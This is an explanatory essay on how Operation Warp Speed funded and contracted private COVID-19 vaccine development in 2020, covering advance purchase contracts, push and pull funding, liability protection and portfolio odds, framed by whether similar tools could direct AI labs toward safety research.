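# Operation Warp Speed: how the US government directed private vaccine development in 2020, and whether the same tools could turn AI labs to safety research

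## What Operation Warp Speed was and who ran it

Operation Warp Speed was a United States government programme that sped up the development, manufacture and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020, two months after the first vaccine trial in people began. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran it together. Private pharmaceutical companies made the vaccines. The government paid them, ordered doses in advance, removed obstacles and took on much of the financial risk. Vaccination of the public began on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus.

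That speed has made the programme a standard reference for getting private industry to produce something quickly. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, discusses calls to repeat it for Alzheimer's disease and for removing carbon from the atmosphere. Private companies also build the most capable AI models, so a government that wanted those companies to turn quickly to safety research (work on making AI systems behave as intended, and on detecting when they do not) might use the same tools. Whether the tools would work there depends on what they did in 2020, which is hard to understand without knowing how long vaccines normally take to develop.

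### The ordinary path of a vaccine

*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sets out the usual sequence of vaccine development. It begins with exploratory laboratory work, in which researchers choose a target on the virus and a candidate vaccine to aim at it. For COVID-19 the target was the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. In preclinical work, researchers then test the candidate in cells and animals to see whether it looks safe and provokes a protective immune response.

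The vaccine is then tested in people in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 healthy volunteers and checks safety and side effects as the dose increases. Phase 2 involves a few dozen to a few hundred people and looks for early evidence that the vaccine works, along with its common short-term side effects. Phase 3 normally enrols several hundred to several thousand people, including some at higher risk of infection, and provides the main evidence of whether the vaccine protects them. If the results are good enough, the company applies for a licence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the trial data and the manufacturing process. Companies usually wait until about this point to build large-scale factories, though they have to make some doses earlier so that the FDA can inspect the process.

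All this generally takes ten years or more. According to BioCentury, no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval and manufacture in under four. Some of that time goes on science that can't be hurried, and some on limiting financial risk. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they work one phase at a time because each is expensive, especially the later ones, and the results help them judge whether the next is worth paying for. This caution is justified, because fewer than 7% of candidates sponsored outside industry are ever licensed. Building or converting a factory is also expensive and can take months or years, and a company that paid for one early could easily end up with nothing to make in it.

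So the biggest costs come last, and a sensible company delays them. It also takes time to review the data from each phase before starting the next. One firm told GAO that it would normally spend about six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but in 2020 it took three weeks.

Public money could remove this kind of delay. In its June 2020 fact sheet, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, HHS said it would run the steps at the same time without skipping any, which "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk." GAO's findings mostly support this. All six companies collected early safety data from small groups before they began large trials. But at least half started phase 1 before they had finished certain animal studies, and either relied on data from other vaccines of the same type or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials.

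### The launch and the goal

In April 2020, two health department officials proposed Operation Warp Speed to the health secretary, Alex Azar, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*. They were Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response, and Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre that regulates vaccines. Marks, a Star Trek fan, chose the name. Scientific American reports that Azar had by then largely lost his place on the White House coronavirus task force, and the proposal gave him something to sell to the administration. He took it to Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and senior adviser, and Trump approved it.

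Operation Warp Speed's stated delivery goal changed during 2020. The launch announcement, as quoted in KFF's *President Trump Discusses U.S. Efforts To Develop COVID-19 Vaccine*, promised only "substantial quantities" by January 2021. In June, HHS aimed to deliver all 300 million doses by January. The December edition of HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* gave the target as 300 million doses "with the initial doses available by January 2021", which is the version GAO used and the one people usually cite. The difference matters when grading the programme, because it had the first doses available by January 2021 but fell far short of delivering 300 million by then.

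Even the programme's leaders described its objective inconsistently. In his Senate testimony, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, Perna (2021) gave the objective as enough vaccine for 300 million people by mid-2021, and a little later spoke of 300 million doses in the same period. Most of the vaccines needed two doses per person, so the first target required nearly twice as many doses as the second.

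### Two departments and two leaders

Azar and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, oversaw the programme. Under them, the chief adviser was Moncef Slaoui, a scientist who had run the vaccine business of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and had worked on 14 vaccines that won approval. The chief operating officer was General Gustave Perna, who headed the US Army Materiel Command and knew supply chains. Experts from HHS led the work on the vaccines themselves, while the defence department worked with health officials on supply, production and distribution. About 100 service members and civilian defence staff took part.

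Slaoui's appointment was awkward because he sat on the board of Moderna, one of the companies developing a vaccine. He resigned from the board, sold his shares and took no salary, according to Vanity Fair (2023). He also seems to have been the only candidate who thought the goal was achievable. Adam Boehler, a founding member of the programme, recalled in the Washington Examiner's *A founding member of Operation Warp Speed’s advice to the Biden administration* (2021) that the team interviewed four people, and that three of them called a safe and highly effective vaccine within a year flatly impossible.

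Slaoui told an interviewer, in an article that 1619 Education carries, that his first question to the two secretaries and Kushner was whether anyone would interfere. The structure largely addressed this concern. Slaoui and Perna answered to a board of the two secretaries and officials from the White House task force. But D'Souza and colleagues say the two men needed no permission for most decisions and could coordinate across agencies on their own authority.

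It is less clear how much of this another government could copy. Azar told the newsletter Statecraft that he and Esper were good friends, and that the partnership began with a weekend call to Esper's mobile phone, in which Esper immediately offered him the whole defence department's help. Azar doubted that earlier defence secretaries would have done the same.

The FDA had to judge the products that the programme was paying for, but at first the two were not clearly separate. Citeline's *Trump’s ‘Warp Speed’ Initiative Could Fund 3 to 5 Large-Scale COVID Vaccine* reported at the launch that Trump had picked two of the FDA's most senior officials, Marks and Janet Woodcock, for leading roles. The June fact sheet listed the FDA among the programme's partners, but the December edition left it out.

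The FDA helped the companies move faster by publishing guidance in June 2020 on how to speed up development, giving them quick feedback and letting trial phases overlap. But it still decided whether a vaccine could be used. It allowed the first vaccines under emergency use authorizations, which temporarily permit the use of an unlicensed product during a declared emergency. By law, a company must show that its product may be effective and that the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA also asked for phase 3 results that clearly demonstrated safety and effectiveness. The FDA was only partly separate from the program buying the vaccines, because it is part of HHS and Azar oversaw both.

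### What it cost

Operation Warp Speed never had a single budget. Congress had directed almost $10 billion to it through pandemic relief laws, according to HHS, and had left the department other money that it could use flexibly. Azar told Statecraft that the programme would not have happened if the department had needed a new appropriation from Congress.

Estimates of the total vary by more than a factor of two. GAO reported that the two departments had obligated (legally committed) about $13 billion as of 31 December 2020. D'Souza and colleagues write that most accounts give a budget of $18 billion, while Kadlec and Paul Mango, another health official on the programme, suggest $26–30 billion. Azar has put it at $26 billion. In February 2021, Perna spoke of more than $31 billion in contracts for the operation, which covered treatments as well as vaccines.

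Much of the gap probably comes from when the totals were calculated and what they included. The government kept ordering doses through the winter, so later totals are higher. It was also unclear which spending belonged to the programme. By the end of October 2020, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS office that funds emergency medical products, had allocated $9.6 billion to COVID-19 vaccine work inside Warp Speed and another $5.7 billion outside it (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Including the second amount makes the reported total much higher.

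### The six companies

More than 100 vaccine candidates were in development when the programme began. Officials chose 14, planned to cut those to about seven, and eventually backed six. The six used three technologies, all of which expose the immune system to the spike protein so that it learns to recognise the virus.

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines deliver genetic instructions in tiny particles of fat, and the body's cells use them to make the COVID-19 virus's spike protein. Viral vector vaccines carry the instructions inside a different, harmless virus that cannot reproduce. Protein vaccines contain the purified spike protein itself, usually with an added ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Only protein vaccines had a long record, including those for hepatitis B and tetanus. No US-licensed vaccine had used either of the other two methods. None of the three requires growing the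 COVID-19 virus, which saved time.

The figures below, as of 1 March 2021, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). They include both purchases and any separate development funding.

| Company | Technology | Doses ordered | Contract value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 300 million | $5.97 billion |
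| Moderna | mRNA | 300 million | $5.89 billion |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford University | Viral vector | 300 million | $1.2 billion |
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Viral vector | 100 million | $1.46 billion |
| Novavax | Protein | 100 million | $1.6 billion |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | 100 million | $2.07 billion |

The contracts total about $18.2 billion for 1.2 billion doses. That is far more than the country could use if every vaccine worked, but the planners did not expect all of them to work.

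### Why the government did not make the vaccines itself

In the spring of 2020, many people compared Operation Warp Speed to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine* (Jacobs and Armstrong, 2020) made the comparison two weeks before the launch. Trump made it in the Rose Garden, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Introduces ‘Warp Speed’ Leaders to Hasten Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020). Kadlec confirmed to D'Souza and colleagues in 2024 that the planners had used the Manhattan Project as their model.

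Boehler remembers it differently. He wrote in the Washington Examiner that some of the team started out with a Manhattan Project in mind, by which they meant federal control of the whole process. He says they gave up that idea once they saw that the big drugmakers would get to a vaccine faster than any federal agency could.

The two recollections can be reconciled, because the planners kept the Manhattan Project's structure but dropped the idea that the government should direct the technical work itself. They paired a scientist with a general, pursued several technical approaches at once, and started building production plants before anyone knew which approach would succeed. The companies already had the technologies, the trial experience and at least some of the factories, all of which a federal agency would have had to build during a pandemic. Azar argued to Statecraft that the companies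 had an advantage in knowledge as well as speed, because officials do not run pharmaceutical businesses and do not understand their manufacturing processes or internal incentives. Mango's book on the programme, as summarised in BioSpace's *Book Review*, lists among its principles keeping the government away from things that the private sector does better.

These recollections come from insiders in a Republican administration, and Boehler later ran a healthcare investment firm, so one might expect them to be generous to the companies. American Affairs objects that it is absurd to credit the market for a programme the government organised and led, and notes that private companies also worked on the Manhattan Project.

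There is something in this. Drug companies normally write their own trial protocols, for example, and under Warp Speed the government oversaw them. Marks had wanted to go further, with a master protocol, a single trial design that would test several vaccines together. Others disagreed, and the companies ran separate trials that measured the same outcomes in the same way. Most of the programme worked like this, with the companies doing the technical work and the government setting some of the terms. It used the following tools:

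- Advance purchase contracts: the government ordered a set number of doses before any vaccine had approval.
- Push funding: it covered companies' development and factory costs as they worked, whether or not they succeeded.
- Other transaction agreements: it signed flexible contracts, exempt from most federal purchasing rules, for about $8.8 billion of the $13 billion.
- Several candidates at once: it backed six vaccines on three technologies, in case some failed.
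- At-risk manufacturing: it paid for factories and doses during the trials, knowing that it might have to throw the doses away.
- Priority ratings: it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to move 18 supply contracts to the front of suppliers' queues.
- Military staff: logistics officers planned deliveries, and Army engineers oversaw factory expansions.
- Help at the border: officials sped up visas for foreign technicians and customs clearance for equipment.
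- Faster review: the FDA let trial phases overlap and used emergency authorization ahead of full licensing.

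## Contracts that paid for vaccines before any had been approved

Most of a vaccine's cost comes before the first sale. Suppose a firm spends $1 billion on trials and a factory, and each dose then costs $2 to make. Once the billion is spent, the firm does better selling doses at $3 than not selling them. A government buying for a whole country knows this, so it has a strong incentive to offer only $3, even though officials may have suggested a higher price beforehand. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, explains that firms foresee it and invest too little, so too few vaccines get developed and made. As the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009–10 waned, some governments withdrew their funding and left companies unable to recover their costs, which Bown thinks may have made companies warier in 2020.

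A firm may have little reason to hurry even when the government keeps its word. D'Souza and colleagues point out that a firm may get a similar price for a vaccine now or in five years, although in a pandemic the delay harms everyone else enormously. They cite an estimate that vaccine capacity installed early in the pandemic was worth $5,800 to the world per course, meaning one person's full set of doses. The United States paid at most about $40 per course.

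An advance purchase contract deals with hold-up by making the promise legally binding. The government and the firm agree on a quantity and a price before the firm makes its big investments, so the government can't later bargain the price down. Which side bears the loss if the vaccine fails depends on when payment is due.

### What it costs to pay only for success

Pull funding pays only for a successful result, such as an authorised vaccine or a delivered dose, whereas push funding covers a firm's costs as they arise. If a firm relies on pull funding alone, the payment for success has to be large enough to compensate for the risk of failure.

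Let C be what the firm must invest, p its probability of success and R the payment it gets if it succeeds. On average the firm receives p × R, so it breaks even only if p × R is at least C. Rearranged, that gives

R ≥ C/p

A firm with an even chance therefore needs twice its investment, and a firm with a one-in-ten chance needs ten times. For simplicity, the rule leaves out the cost of making each dose and the profit investors want, both of which would raise R.

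D'Souza and colleagues use this to compare the two kinds of funding. They imagine two firms that must each invest $1 billion, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. The first needs a prize of $2 billion and the second needs $10 billion. If the government wants both to take part and offers everyone the same prize, it has to offer $10 billion. Its expected bill is $10 billion × (0.5 + 0.1), or $6 billion. With push funding, it could pay each firm's $1 billion of costs, or $2 billion in total.

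All of the extra $4 billion goes to the stronger firm, which can expect $5 billion in return for investing $1 billion. The government could avoid this by offering each firm its own break-even prize, which would bring the expected cost back down to $2 billion. But it would need to know each firm's true odds of success, and firms would have good reason to understate them to get a bigger prize.

Push funding has other advantages in an emergency. The government can pay a firm to build a factory early. A pull contract can encourage speed only through bonuses for early delivery or penalties for late delivery, which add to the firm's risk because delays are often outside its control. Under a pull contract, a small company such as Moderna might also be unable to raise enough money quickly, however large the prize.

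The weaknesses of push funding come from paying for effort. Officials may not know which firms are serious, and may end up funding researchers' pet projects while missing better candidates. Firms may overstate their costs or charge the government for overheads from other parts of the business. And a firm that has already recovered its costs has less reason to do the tedious work of turning a successful trial into hundreds of millions of usable doses. A price per dose gives it that reason, provided both sides can specify in advance what counts as success. (This was fairly easy for a COVID-19 vaccine, and is much harder for AI safety research.)

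Ahuja and colleagues, economists whose work D'Souza and colleagues draw on, recommended covering most of a firm's costs, perhaps 85%, with push funding and leaving the remaining 15% to pull funding. In the two-firm example, the government would give each firm $850 million as it worked. The weaker firm would then have $150 million at stake and would need a prize of $1.5 billion. Offering both firms that prize brings the government's expected spending to $1.7 billion in push funding plus $0.9 billion in prizes, or $2.6 billion. That is $0.6 billion more than push funding alone, but both firms now lose money if they fail.

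D'Souza and colleagues describe Operation Warp Speed as a mixture of push and pull funding. In their account, every company had a purchase contract that promised payment per dose once the FDA authorised the vaccine, and every company except Pfizer also had push funding. But according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), only Pfizer had to wait for authorisation to be paid. The other five companies could collect money under their purchase contracts as they reached agreed milestones, so those contracts also contained a good deal of push funding.

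### Moderna's contract

Moderna had never brought a product to market and had no commercial-scale manufacturing. The government began paying for its vaccine in April 2020, before Operation Warp Speed existed, with a $430 million award for trials and early work on manufacturing. Bown notes that this award set milestones at which officials would make a "go/no go" decision, so they could stop paying if the results were poor. Moderna received another $53 million in May to expand manufacturing and $472 million in July for its phase 3 trial. By then the government had committed about $955 million to the vaccine but had not yet bought any doses for the public.

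The purchase came in August, in a contract from the Army Contracting Command (2020). Its main terms were these:

- Quantity and price: Moderna would make 100 million doses at a fixed $12.25 each, in four batches that grew from 15 million to 33 million doses.
- Speed bonus: Moderna would earn another $3 a dose if the FDA authorised or licensed the vaccine by 31 January 2021.
- Options: the government could buy up to 400 million more doses, in lots of 100 million, at $16.50 each.
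- Inspection: Moderna had to accept scheduled and unscheduled visits from BARDA and the FDA, and report how it would fix any problems that a BARDA audit found.
- Storage: Moderna had to store up to 100 million doses until the government wanted them.

The bonus was worth up to $300 million, which brought the contract's total value to $1.525 billion. The Army would pay it batch by batch as it accepted the doses, so Moderna couldn't collect the whole bonus by winning authorisation and then delivering slowly. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December 2020, six weeks before the deadline. It's hard to know how much the bonus contributed, because Moderna already had strong reasons to be early, including the options, which the government was unlikely to use if a rival's vaccine was authorised first.

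The options also protected the government from hold-up, because a company with one of the few working vaccines in a pandemic could demand a very high price. In August, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, officials fixed the price of later doses so that they wouldn't have to negotiate it in December with less bargaining power.

GAO reports that Moderna was paid as it reached milestones, which helped its cash flow, and did not need authorisation first. The government could cancel the contract for its own convenience or if Moderna failed to get authorisation. It could also order work to stop for up to 30 days, instead of the usual 90. If Moderna kept working after such an order, it did so at its own expense.

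Under these terms, firms could generally expect payment for the work they had done, but the government could cancel the rest of the order. That is narrower protection than a guaranteed purchase, which is how the contracts are usually described. The Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), for example, describes every contract except Pfizer's as a commitment to buy vaccines even if the FDA never authorised them.

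### Pfizer's contract

Pfizer chose to pay for its own trials and factories, which it was large enough to do. Its agreement of 21 July 2020, set out in the Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020), describes the trials, FDA applications and factory preparation that Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were carrying out without US government funding. The government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each. Pfizer (2020) announced that the government could acquire up to 500 million more.

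The agreement with Pfizer was purely pull funding, since the government would pay only after the FDA had authorised or licensed the vaccine, and only as doses arrived. If Pfizer stopped development because of safety or efficacy data, the government could end the agreement within 30 days at no cost.

Pfizer's $1.95 billion order was also a small incentive on its own. D'Souza and colleagues reproduce a model that gave the leading mRNA candidate about a 22% chance of success. At those odds, the order was worth about $420 million on average, before the cost of making any doses. That is less than the government gave Moderna for its phase 3 trial alone. Pfizer presumably expected better odds or was counting on later orders and sales abroad, and probably both. Its contract is therefore weak evidence that a US purchase order alone can persuade a company to invest. Pfizer's size and the demand for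 vaccines in the rest of the world may better explain its decision.

In return for taking the risk, Pfizer gave the government less access to its factories. At the other five companies, officials could work inside the factories under what GAO calls a "person in plant" provision. According to the Institute for Progress, officers from the Army, BARDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, constantly reported problems in the plants. Pfizer's agreement had no such provision, which company representatives told GAO was because Pfizer had not accepted government funding. Officials therefore knew less about its production. This became a handicap late in 2020, when Pfizer ran short of supplies and asked for a priority rating of the kind it had earlier refused.

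Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said that the company had started trials and large-scale manufacturing "at our own risk". He said he had turned down development money to stay free of government bureaucracy. American Affairs suggests that Pfizer may also have wanted to keep the public from gaining any claim on its intellectual property. It also points out that BioNTech had $445 million from the German government, so German taxpayers, but not American ones, carried some of the partnership's risk.

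The two approaches cost the United States almost the same per dose. According to the Congressional Research Service totals given earlier, the first 300 million doses from Moderna came to about $19.60 each, including development money, and Pfizer's came to about $19.90. If the vaccines had failed, the government would have lost most of what it had paid Moderna and nothing on Pfizer. However, only Moderna's contract let the government observe manufacturing.

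### The other four companies

The remaining companies had purchase agreements more like Moderna's, in which the government paid at milestones. The agreements differed mainly in how the government could withdraw and what it would then owe. The table gives GAO's summary of these companies' first production awards, each for 100 million doses.

| Company | Award | When the government could cancel | What it would then owe |
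|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | $1 billion, August 2020 | If the company stopped development, lost its authorisation for good, or left a serious manufacturing fault unfixed for 30 days | If development stopped or authorisation was lost: full price for finished doses and part of the price for unfinished ones |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | If the FDA halted trials for long enough or revoked authorisation, if the company stopped development over safety or efficacy, or if cancelling was in the government's interest | Payment for the share of work completed, plus reasonable cancellation costs; certain milestones in full if the government simply chose to leave |
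| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | Whenever cancelling was in the government's interest | A negotiated payment for work done |
| Sanofi/GSK | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | Whenever cancelling was in the government's interest | A negotiated payment for work done |

Defence officials told GAO that these terms let them increase or reduce their reliance on each company as they learned about its vaccine. The FDA had not authorised the vaccines from AstraZeneca, Novavax or Sanofi by the end of 2021. Bown finds that the United States nevertheless appears to have met its obligations to all three companies, and argues that this makes similar promises in future more believable.

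### Protection from lawsuits

A company also had to consider the legal claims it could face if its vaccine succeeded. When hundreds of millions of people take a new vaccine, some will suffer rare side effects, and many more will fall ill by coincidence and blame the vaccine. If a firm expects to pay L in claims after a launch, its break-even payment rises from C/p to C/p + L. L is hard to estimate for a new technology, and insurers may refuse to cover it. In 1976, insurers refused to cover the manufacturers of a swine flu vaccine, until Congress agreed that claimants would sue the government instead.

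The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 removed most of this risk. It lets the health secretary issue a declaration that protects companies, distributors and health workers from claims over injuries caused by emergency medical products. Azar issued one for COVID-19 in March 2020, two months before Operation Warp Speed began. People can still sue over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, but only in the federal court in Washington. Everyone else has to apply to a federal compensation fund, generally within a year of receiving the product. The fund can pay medical costs, lost income and death benefits, but not damages for pain and suffering.

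This protection did not depend on accepting development money, so Pfizer had it too. Pfizer said it had invested "at our own risk," but taxpayers and the injured bore one large risk, the cost of rare injuries. With lawsuits mostly ruled out, keeping manufacturers careful depended more on the FDA's review.

### Contracts outside the ordinary rules

Federal agencies normally buy things under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules covering areas such as competition, accounting and intellectual property. Companies often find these rules burdensome. Michael Callahan, who advised Kadlec on COVID-19, told American Affairs that several promising biotech companies had gone bankrupt while trying to sign contracts with federal agencies.

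Other transaction agreements are exempt from these rules, and the two sides can start with a "blank sheet of paper" (GAO, *COVID-19 Contracting Actions Needed to Enhance Transparency and Oversight of Selected Awards*, 2021). An agency may use these agreements only if Congress has authorised it to. BARDA's authority covered advanced research and development but not production, while the defence department's covered research, prototypes and production. HHS was also short of contracting staff. These are the main reasons the Army signed most of the agreements for a health programme.

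Five of the six companies had these agreements, and Moderna had ordinary procurement contracts. To use its authority, the Army had to call the five large manufacturing deals "prototype" projects. In Pfizer's case, the prototype was a demonstration that the company could make 100 million doses under pandemic conditions, which was a very loose use of the word. When the government wanted more doses in December 2020, Pfizer had not yet delivered the first 100 million, so the prototype was officially unfinished. The department therefore could not award a follow-on production agreement without competition, and it bought the next 200 million doses with ordinary contracts.

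Officials told GAO that speed was one of their main reasons for choosing other transaction agreements. American Affairs reports that deals which normally take six months took three weeks, but the six vaccine agreements GAO timed took longer. They took from 27 days to about eight months between the government's request for proposals and the award, with a median of 54 days. That is still fast, but the type of agreement probably doesn't explain it. Before the pandemic, GAO had found a median of nearly ten months for 11 of the defence department's prototype agreements, and about nine months for 129 ordinary weapons contracts. Moderna's ordinary contract was also quick. It cites paperwork dated 10 July, and the Army signed it on 11 August, using an exemption from full and open competition.

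Several shortcuts had more to do with the emergency. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, let lower-level officials approve very large agreements and let the defence department notify Congress afterwards instead of the usual 30 days beforehand. The department informed the relevant committees within a week of each of its five vaccine awards. Officials also let companies start work before the terms were final. The agreement the Army Contracting Command (2020) issued to AstraZeneca on 28 October was "undefinitized", meaning that important terms remained open. The Sanofi and Novavax agreements were also undefinitized, and all three were settled only in December. An earlier HHS award to AstraZeneca had even left open what intellectual property rights the government would get.

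### Patents and prices

Flexible terms let companies negotiate to weaken or remove rights that the government usually keeps. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a company can own the inventions it makes with federal money, but the government may "march in" and have someone else make the product if the company can't or won't supply it on reasonable terms. KPBS (2020) reported that some companies in Operation Warp Speed had narrowed this right in their contracts, and that Pfizer's contract ruled it out. Drug companies have long denied that march-in rights can be used against high prices, but critics told KPBS that the companies' efforts to weaken those rights suggested otherwise.

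The right may have been of little use here. It covers only inventions that a company conceives or first makes work under the federal agreement, and contracting officials told GAO that they knew of none that would come out of the Warp Speed contracts. The companies, and in part the government, had developed the underlying technology earlier. Also, no agency had used march-in rights by 2020.

DARPA, the defence department's research agency, had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology, and NIH scientists helped develop the vaccine. Department lawyers nevertheless concluded that the government did not own, wholly or in substantial part, the patents that the six companies called essential. GAO did not independently check that conclusion.

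The department instead negotiated a right to keep production going. If a company could not supply enough doses and decided to stop making the vaccine, or went bankrupt, it would have to license its formula and know-how so that another manufacturer could produce the vaccine for the government. Five companies accepted this clause, but Pfizer did not. GAO found that the clause did not cover three situations that seem at least as likely: a company has quality problems but wants to carry on, the government wants a second manufacturer to increase supply, or a company sharply raises its price on a later order.

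Officials replied that competition among several vaccines would make price gouging unlikely, and that they could use the Defense Production Act to increase manufacturing capacity. They also doubted that another firm could take over production quickly or cheaply enough to be worthwhile, and said it might be better to buy more of a different vaccine. Their doubt was fair, because a firm that knows a vaccine's formula still needs trained staff and a working factory to make it.

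The reply on prices is weaker. Bown's list of contracts includes a July 2021 order for 200 million Pfizer doses at $4.87 billion, or about $24.35 each. That is a quarter more than Pfizer's first price, although the government may have been buying a somewhat different package. The government's June 2021 order from Moderna cost about $16.50 a dose, the option price set in August 2020. With only two mRNA vaccines in wide use, a price agreed in advance seems to have protected the government better than competition did.

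### Secrecy

The spending was hard to trace. The defence department placed several of its largest agreements through Advanced Technology International, a firm that manages a consortium of medical contractors. The firm charged only $97,500 to administer the $1.95 billion Pfizer deal. But the federal spending database listed it as the recipient of $7.2 billion, although nearly all of that money had gone to five pharmaceutical companies. GAO found another $1.6 billion in agreements that three departments had not properly identified as COVID-19 spending. It also warned that consortium managers can do work closely tied to awarding contracts, and that two of the departments had no policy for the closer supervision this requires.

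GAO made 14 recommendations, and the agencies accepted 11. Most of the vaccine contracts are now public, and the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) keeps a list of them, but the published versions have large gaps. The government redacted the expected production rates and much of the delivery schedule in Pfizer's agreement, and the deadlines for officials to use their options in Moderna's. Bown judged that enough remained to understand the general approach, which is probably right, but outsiders could not have used the published versions at the time to check whether a company was on schedule.

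Matthew Hepburn, who led vaccine development for the defence department, defended the contracts because he said they gave the government real control. He told American Affairs that officials had people in place to make sure the big drug companies kept their agreements, and legal means to enforce them. American Affairs contrasts this with the European Commission, which bargained for months, got slightly lower prices and had "almost no supply". That was roughly true at first. The United States had 100 million doses by February 2021, before any other economy except China. But Bown's figures show that the European Union overtook total US production in May, so whatever Europe lost by bargaining harder, it caught up in output within months.

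## Backing several vaccines at once and manufacturing before approval

An advance order gives a company a reason to make a vaccine, but the vaccine may still fail. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) used past trials and discussions with experts to estimate each COVID-19 candidate's chance of working and quickly reaching large-scale production. As of August 2020, they put that chance at only 28.8% for even the best candidates, so the government had to back several. Vaccines that share a technology tend to fail together, which makes it harder to choose which ones to back.

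### Why success odds do not simply combine

D'Souza and colleagues illustrate the problem with a government that picks the four candidates with the best individual odds of success, 28.8% each. If the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be 0.712⁴, or 25.7%, leaving a 74.3% chance of at least one success.

But three of these four candidates use inactivated virus, meaning whole virus particles killed so that they can't infect anyone. If killed virus protects poorly against COVID-19, all three will fail, and only the fourth, a viral vector vaccine, could still work.

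Ahuja and colleagues handle this by splitting success into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- A COVID-19 vaccine is possible at all: 90%.
- The technology works against this virus: 80% for established technologies, 60% for mRNA and 40% for DNA vaccines.
- The particular version of the technology works, such as a common cold virus rather than a measles virus as the carrier: 80%.
- The individual candidate gets through its remaining trials and into large-scale production: 50% if it is already in phase 3, falling to 14% if it has not yet reached human trials.

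For a phase 3 candidate on an established technology, that gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28.8%. Every candidate depends on the first condition, and candidates of the same type also share the second and third.

The four-candidate calculation then goes as follows. Assume for the moment that a COVID-19 vaccine is possible. The killed-virus technology and its one version both work with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If they do, each of the three candidates has an even chance, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The group as a whole therefore produces a vaccine 56% of the time (0.64 × 0.875) and fails 44% of the time. The viral vector candidate fails 68% of the time. Putting back the 10% risk that no vaccine is possible, the chance of at least one success is

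0.9 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.68) = 63.1%

So the shared technology costs the portfolio about 11 percentage points. Now replace one of the killed-virus candidates with an mRNA candidate, whose own chance of success is only 21.6% because no one had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine. The two remaining killed-virus candidates both fail 52% of the time and the mRNA candidate fails 76% of the time, which gives

0.9 × (1 − 0.52 × 0.68 × 0.76) = 65.8%

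Replacing a third killed-virus vaccine with an mRNA vaccine improves the portfolio, even though the mRNA vaccine is a worse candidate on its own. A third killed-virus vaccine helps only if the technology works and the other two fail for reasons unrelated to it. An mRNA vaccine can also succeed when killed-virus technology doesn't work at all. The swap raises the chance of at least one success by 2.7 percentage points, which is worth $27 billion if a successful vaccine saves $1 trillion.

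These inputs are partly guesswork, and D'Souza and colleagues note that some experts put mRNA's chances close to zero. By the same arithmetic, the swap improves the portfolio only if the mRNA candidate's own chance of success is above about 14%, so a planner who trusted the sceptics would have kept the third killed-virus vaccine.

Operation Warp Speed's planners considered four vaccine technologies and backed two candidates from each of three. None of the six was a killed-virus vaccine. According to GAO, the planners wanted candidates with good early data that could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020, from companies that could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The production requirement favoured technologies that allowed fast manufacturing, even if they were unproven.

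Without government direction, companies might not have spread out this way. D'Souza and colleagues draw on a theoretical model by Hopenhayn and Squintani, in which researchers crowd into the most promising areas because they ignore the returns they take from others already working there. By that reasoning, a government should reconsider technologies that seem harder, because too few companies will be trying them.

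All six candidates still shared a weakness because they targeted the original virus's spike protein. Warp Speed did not back vaccines with a second target, which might have coped better with new variants. D'Souza and colleagues think that choice was probably reasonable, because a more ambitious vaccine could have taken longer or failed.

### How many candidates to back

Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, ranked the candidates by adding, at each step, the one that most raised the chance of at least one success. The gains fall quickly:

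| Candidates backed | Chance of at least one success | Gain from the last one added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 28.8 |
| 2 | 48.4% | 19.6 |
| 3 | 58.4% | 10.0 |
| 4 | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| 6 | 74.5% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 82.1% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 85.8% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 87.3% | 0.2 |

On these figures, even the best six candidates had about a one in four chance of producing no successful vaccine. No portfolio could have more than a 90% chance of success, because of the risk that no COVID-19 vaccine would work.

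With people dying and businesses closed, it made more sense to pay for all the vaccine candidates at once than to try them one after another. A government could save money by trying them in sequence and stopping at the first success, but if each took a year, the fourth would not be ready for four years.

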